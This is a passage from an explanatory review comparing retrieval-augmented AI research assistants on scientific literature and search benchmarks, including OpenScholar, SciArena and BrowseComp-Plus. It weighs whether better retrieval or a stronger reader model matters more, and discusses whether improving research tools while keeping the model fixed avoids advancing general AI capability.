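| Agent | 100,000 web documents (830 questions) | 6 million Wikipedia articles (232 questions) | 553 million web documents (57 questions) |
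|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% | 34.1% | 35.1% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.1% | 28.5% | 45.6% |

The questions differ between collections, so the drop in scores is not due to size alone. But the three agents answered the same questions within each collection, and GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen3.8-27B grew from 8 points to 17 and then 33. The smaller models came close to GPT-5.4 only where the evidence was relatively easy to find. With 57 questions, each answer is worth almost 2 points, so the order of the two smaller models on the largest collection is uncertain.

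The search software also mattered more in the large collections, even for a strong agent like GPT-5.4. All the systems that Vuong and colleagues compared used the same embedding retriever, but only theirs reranked the results and returned selected snippets. With GPT-5.4, their system beat the next best by 3.5 points on the original collection, 8.6 on Wikipedia and 12.3 on the largest collection.

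Searching with shell commands becomes impractical much sooner. When Li and colleagues doubled the original collection to 200,000 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions and needed more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and in 20 of the 100 searches the agent ran out of tool calls before finishing.

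## Assistants for scientific literature: better retrieval or a better reader?

Each BrowseComp-Plus question has one short answer. Researchers more often ask open questions, such as how to cool levitated nanoparticles, and a useful answer takes several paragraphs and cites many papers. To write one, an assistant has to find the papers, quote them correctly, compare their findings and judge which matter. Better retrieval helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

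### OpenScholar: one pipeline, two readers

Akari Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) built OpenScholar, an open assistant for research questions. Their study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

Ai2's *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* describes a system whose datastore holds passages from 45 million open-access papers. A retriever finds candidate passages, and a reranker picks the best of them. The reader writes a draft with citations, then writes feedback on it. The system retrieves more papers to fill the gaps, the reader revises the draft, and a final step verifies the citations.

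Asai and colleagues trained the usual reader, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on examples from the pipeline. They also ran the pipeline with GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

The correctness figures are based on rubrics that experts wrote for 100 computer science questions. For the preference figures, 20 scientists compared the systems' answers with answers that had each taken an expert about an hour to write. The first row's preference figure comes from Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, and the others come from Ai2.

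| System | Correctness compared with GPT-4o alone | Preferred to the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | – | 31% |
| OpenScholar with the 8B reader | +6.1% | 51.5% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | +12% | 72.1% |

Judging by the scientists' preferences, the pipeline mattered about twice as much as the larger reader. Adding the pipeline raised GPT-4o's preference share by 41 points, while replacing the 8B reader with GPT-4o inside the pipeline added 21. If both correctness figures refer to the same questions, the small reader in the pipeline achieved about half the improvement in correctness that GPT-4o did.

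The length of the answers may have influenced the scientists' judgments. Answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while those from the human experts averaged 424. According to Times Higher Education, the study attributes OpenScholar's advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth, which are hard to separate from length.

The largest effect was on citations. Without retrieval, GPT-4o and similar models gave false citations in 78–90% of cases. Ai2 reports that the pipeline raised GPT-4o's citation F1 on the computer science questions from 0.1 to 39.5. This score measures how fully and precisely the citations support an answer's statements.

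### Small readers and task routing

*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, April 2026) tests still smaller readers. In its system, a 3-billion-parameter model first sorts each request into one of four types, treating doubtful cases as general questions. For a general question, the system retrieves passages from 165,000 papers. For a summary or a simplified version, it looks for a paper's title in the request and fetches the full text. For a fact about an author or paper, such as a citation count, it queries a database.

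The researchers compared Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of the smaller model they trained on OpenScholar's data. The first two rows below give the average score, from 1 to 5, that grading models assigned to answers drawing on several papers. The last three rows give accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with answers such as yes or no.

| Test | 3B | 8B | 3B after training |
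|---|---|---|---|
| Several papers, no passages | 4.19 | 4.32 | – |
| Several papers, retrieved passages | 3.72 | 4.04 | 3.98 |
| Citation F1 with retrieved passages | 17.7% | 24.9% | 23.9% |
| Biomedical, correct abstract | 62.4% | 75.6% | 62.8% |
| Biomedical, retrieved passages | 49.1% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| Biomedical, no passages | 64.4% | 64.8% | 60.6% |

On questions about several papers, training raised the 3B reader's score almost to that of the untrained 8B reader. Without that training, adding passages lowered the 3B reader's score by 0.47 and the 8B reader's by 0.28. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts full of passages make writing harder for small models. But the scores cover organization, coverage and relevance, so a fluent answer from memory can score well even if its claims are false. Without passages, neither model produced any valid citations.

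On the biomedical questions, poorly matched passages lowered the larger reader's score more. The datastore consists mainly of physics and computer science papers, and its passages lowered the 8B reader's score by 19 points and the 3B reader's by 15, compared with no passages. The 8B reader used the correct abstract much better than the 3B reader did, although that row probably covers a different selection of questions. OpenScholar's 8B reader, whose datastore included biomedicine, scored 76.4% on the retrieval version. Its training also differed, but a suitable datastore probably accounts for much of its 30-point lead over the untrained 8B reader.

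Kelber and colleagues also had the readers write one-sentence summaries of papers. Both untrained readers scored 1.2 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, while an older specialized model had scored 44.9. The test shows little about reader size, because a score as low as 1.2 probably means that the output format or the scoring went wrong.

The paper concludes that small readers can perform nearly as well as larger systems if the retrieval suits the task. The largest reader tested had only 8 billion parameters, though, so this evidence does not extend to the leading models of 2026. The system was also not tested without routing, so the value of that step is unknown.

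### Changing the reader while the passages stay the same

SciArena, a public website run by Ai2 and several universities, gives two models the same question and the same 30 retrieved passages, so differences in retrieval don't affect the comparison. A researcher then votes for the better answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 20,832 votes on 47 models in a version of *SciArena* updated to January 2026.

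They convert the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a model whose rating is *D* points higher should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the votes. The table applies this formula to pairs from the same family.

| Larger reader | Smaller reader | Rating gap | Expected share for the larger reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 55 | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 165 | 72% |
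| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 109 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 51% |

Researchers prefer answers from stronger reader models, but above a certain level the difference is modest. GPT-5 mini would win 42% of votes against GPT-5 at about a fifth of the cost, while GPT-5 nano would win only 22%.

The votes measure preference, not correctness. Still, researchers favored answers whose citations supported the text over those whose citations did not, so they seem to have paid some attention to accuracy. When a second expert judged the same pair of answers, they agreed with the first 82% of the time.

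Retrieval again helped the weaker of two small readers more. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) used the same collection of biomedical abstracts for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On questions about methods and resources, passages raised the 3B model's score from 14% to 26% and the 7B model's from 26% to 30%. On questions about genetic mutations, the gains were almost equal (28 and 27 points). With passages, the 7B model scored higher than the 3B model in all five categories shown.

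Longer writing tasks can reverse this pattern. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) has systems write the related-work section of a recent paper and measures how many key facts from the human-written version they include. In one experiment, the systems received the important references that the human authors had cited instead of searching for their own.

| Sources | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4 |
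|---|---|---|
| Own searches | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| The human authors' key references | 35.0% | 52.8% |

The stronger pair gained 22 points from the better sources and Llama gained 11, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 18. Neither started near the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference. Even with the right references, the stronger pair left out almost half of the key facts. To include more, it would have had to read or select better.

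### Which parts of the work depend on the reader

Access can matter more than the model when an assistant looks for papers. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz and colleagues had collected these articles by hand for a published review.

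On the open web, Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of the articles, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15. After the experimenters logged in to a university library, the same agents found 82 and 79. Much of the gap on the open web came from websites that admitted one agent and blocked the other, so that comparison alone would have suggested a large difference in ability.

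The model still affects a search through its queries. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a standard set of tools for searching scientific papers. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in a simple general-purpose agent raised its score on one paper-finding test by 25 points, but changed its scores on most of the other tests by 5 points or less. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) gave eight models the same search tool and the same requests. They found the target paper 6.2% of the time from a basic request and 48.2% of the time from one with distinctive technical details. The best model averaged 39.0%, so the choice among these models made less difference than the 42-point gap between the two kinds of request.

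Once retrieval has supplied a real text, accurate quotation depends on the reader. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for one supporting quotation from each. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was word for word, while NotebookLM, a Google tool, altered 7 of its 101. In a later essay, NotebookLM credited an article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript. *DeepScholar-Bench* also found a gap when both systems had the human authors' references, with citations supporting the accompanying sentence 94% of the time for the stronger pair and 80% for Llama 4 Scout.

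Al Kalbani and colleagues tested how well the tools compared findings by having each tool write an essay on the whole collection. Two experts rated the essays without knowing which tool had written them. One expert gave Claude Code an average of 4.3 out of 5 and Codex 3.3, while the other rated all three tools between 2.8 and 2.9. Both rated every tool higher on accuracy than on insight. Perfect access to the articles did not produce much insight, partly because the prompt had strict rules against unsupported claims and did not reward interpretation.

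The tools were worst at judging importance. All three recognized the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth. But of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing, Claude Code labeled 40% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. All the tools had the full text, so better retrieval could not have prevented these errors.

Judging which earlier papers could advance a new project is harder still. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which papers had helped, or could have helped, with 207 of their recent projects. Systems had to find these papers among 191,000, given only a description of the problem as it stood at the start. The best retriever placed 48% of them in its top 20. An agent that used GPT-4.1 and a similar retriever scored 42%, and one built on Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51%, though Fable's training data may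 have included the finished projects.

The helpful papers were no more similar to the description than related papers that the scientists had rejected. A retriever that ranks by similarity therefore misses many of them, and the reader can choose only from the papers retrieved. When Kim and colleagues added the missing papers to the candidates, stronger rerankers improved more than weaker ones. How well a system judges importance thus depends on the model, but a stronger model's judgment is useful only if the retriever supplies good candidates.

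### Improving research tools while the model stays fixed

One proposal in debates on AI safety is to improve scientists' research tools through retrieval and leave the underlying model unchanged. This would avoid the possible risks of training a more capable general model. The proposal assumes that retrieval improves answers when the model stays the same, that the improvement is large enough to matter to users, and that work on retrieval neither creates demand for stronger general models nor helps to build them.

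There is good evidence that retrieval can improve a fixed reader's answers. GPT-4o had the same weights inside and outside OpenScholar, and the two coding agents in the Spanish plume test needed only a library login to find far more articles. In *SAGE*, adding keywords and other descriptions to the papers in the datastore consistently improved the results of unchanged search agents.

The effect is not universal. The untrained readers in Kelber and colleagues' biomedical test did worse with poorly matched passages than with none. In *PeerCheck* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of papers, retrieving more documents improved GPT-4o's reviews but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse. OpenScholar's small reader also needed special training, and a strict version of the proposal would rule out such training.

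The improvement is probably large enough for users who want an overview with real citations, since scientists preferred answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to an expert's about 70% of the time. It is less likely to satisfy users who want to know which papers matter, because the tools made serious errors even when given every article.

Users will also compare a tool that keeps an old model with competitors that use newer ones. By SciArena's ratings, a tool that kept GPT-4.1, from April 2025, would win only about 35% of votes against the same tool with GPT-5. But o3, also from April 2025, still ranked first in January 2026, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The newest models had only about 200 votes each, so this ranking is uncertain. Still, a model that starts out strong can apparently stay competitive for some months on questions where retrieval supplies the evidence.

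Bragg and colleagues found that most of their specialized research agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while a simple general-purpose agent did much better. They suggest that developers may have tuned GPT-5 for the simple agent's way of working, and that specialized designs may lose value if such tuning continues. Their best specialized system still outscored the simple agent with GPT-5, 53% to 44%, across all their research tests.

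The least supported assumption is that such work does not contribute to stronger models. Ai2's *Now in Nature* explains that OpenScholar laid the groundwork for a later report-writing tool, and that its computer science questions became a test in *AstaBench*. DR Tulu, an Ai2 system that searches in several steps, also builds on OpenScholar's findings. Zhao and colleagues released their votes partly to help others develop models that better match researchers' standards, and Kim and colleagues call for new ways to train models to search the literature. Each of these projects began with a research tool or a test of one and produced data, tests or goals that developers of general models can use.

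A good research tool could also speed up AI research directly. The projects in *ScholarCatalyst* were all in computer science, and most came from researchers with papers at major AI conferences. A system that found the right earlier papers for such projects would help people who build AI models, even if its own model never changed.

Better retrieval could either lower or raise demand for stronger readers. A small reader with good retrieval can replace a large one for some tasks. According to Ai2, OpenScholar with the 8B reader costs about a hundredth as much to run as PaperQA2, a similar assistant that uses GPT-4o throughout. But in *DeepScholar-Bench*, the stronger system gained twice as many points from better sources as the weaker one did. Where that holds, better retrieval gives users more reason to pay for a stronger reader. None of these studies measured what users bought or which models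 developers trained as a result.

To limit the contribution to general models, a developer could keep the training data, votes and test questions private. That would conflict with a main purpose of OpenScholar, whose makers released all its components so that scientists could inspect and extend it.
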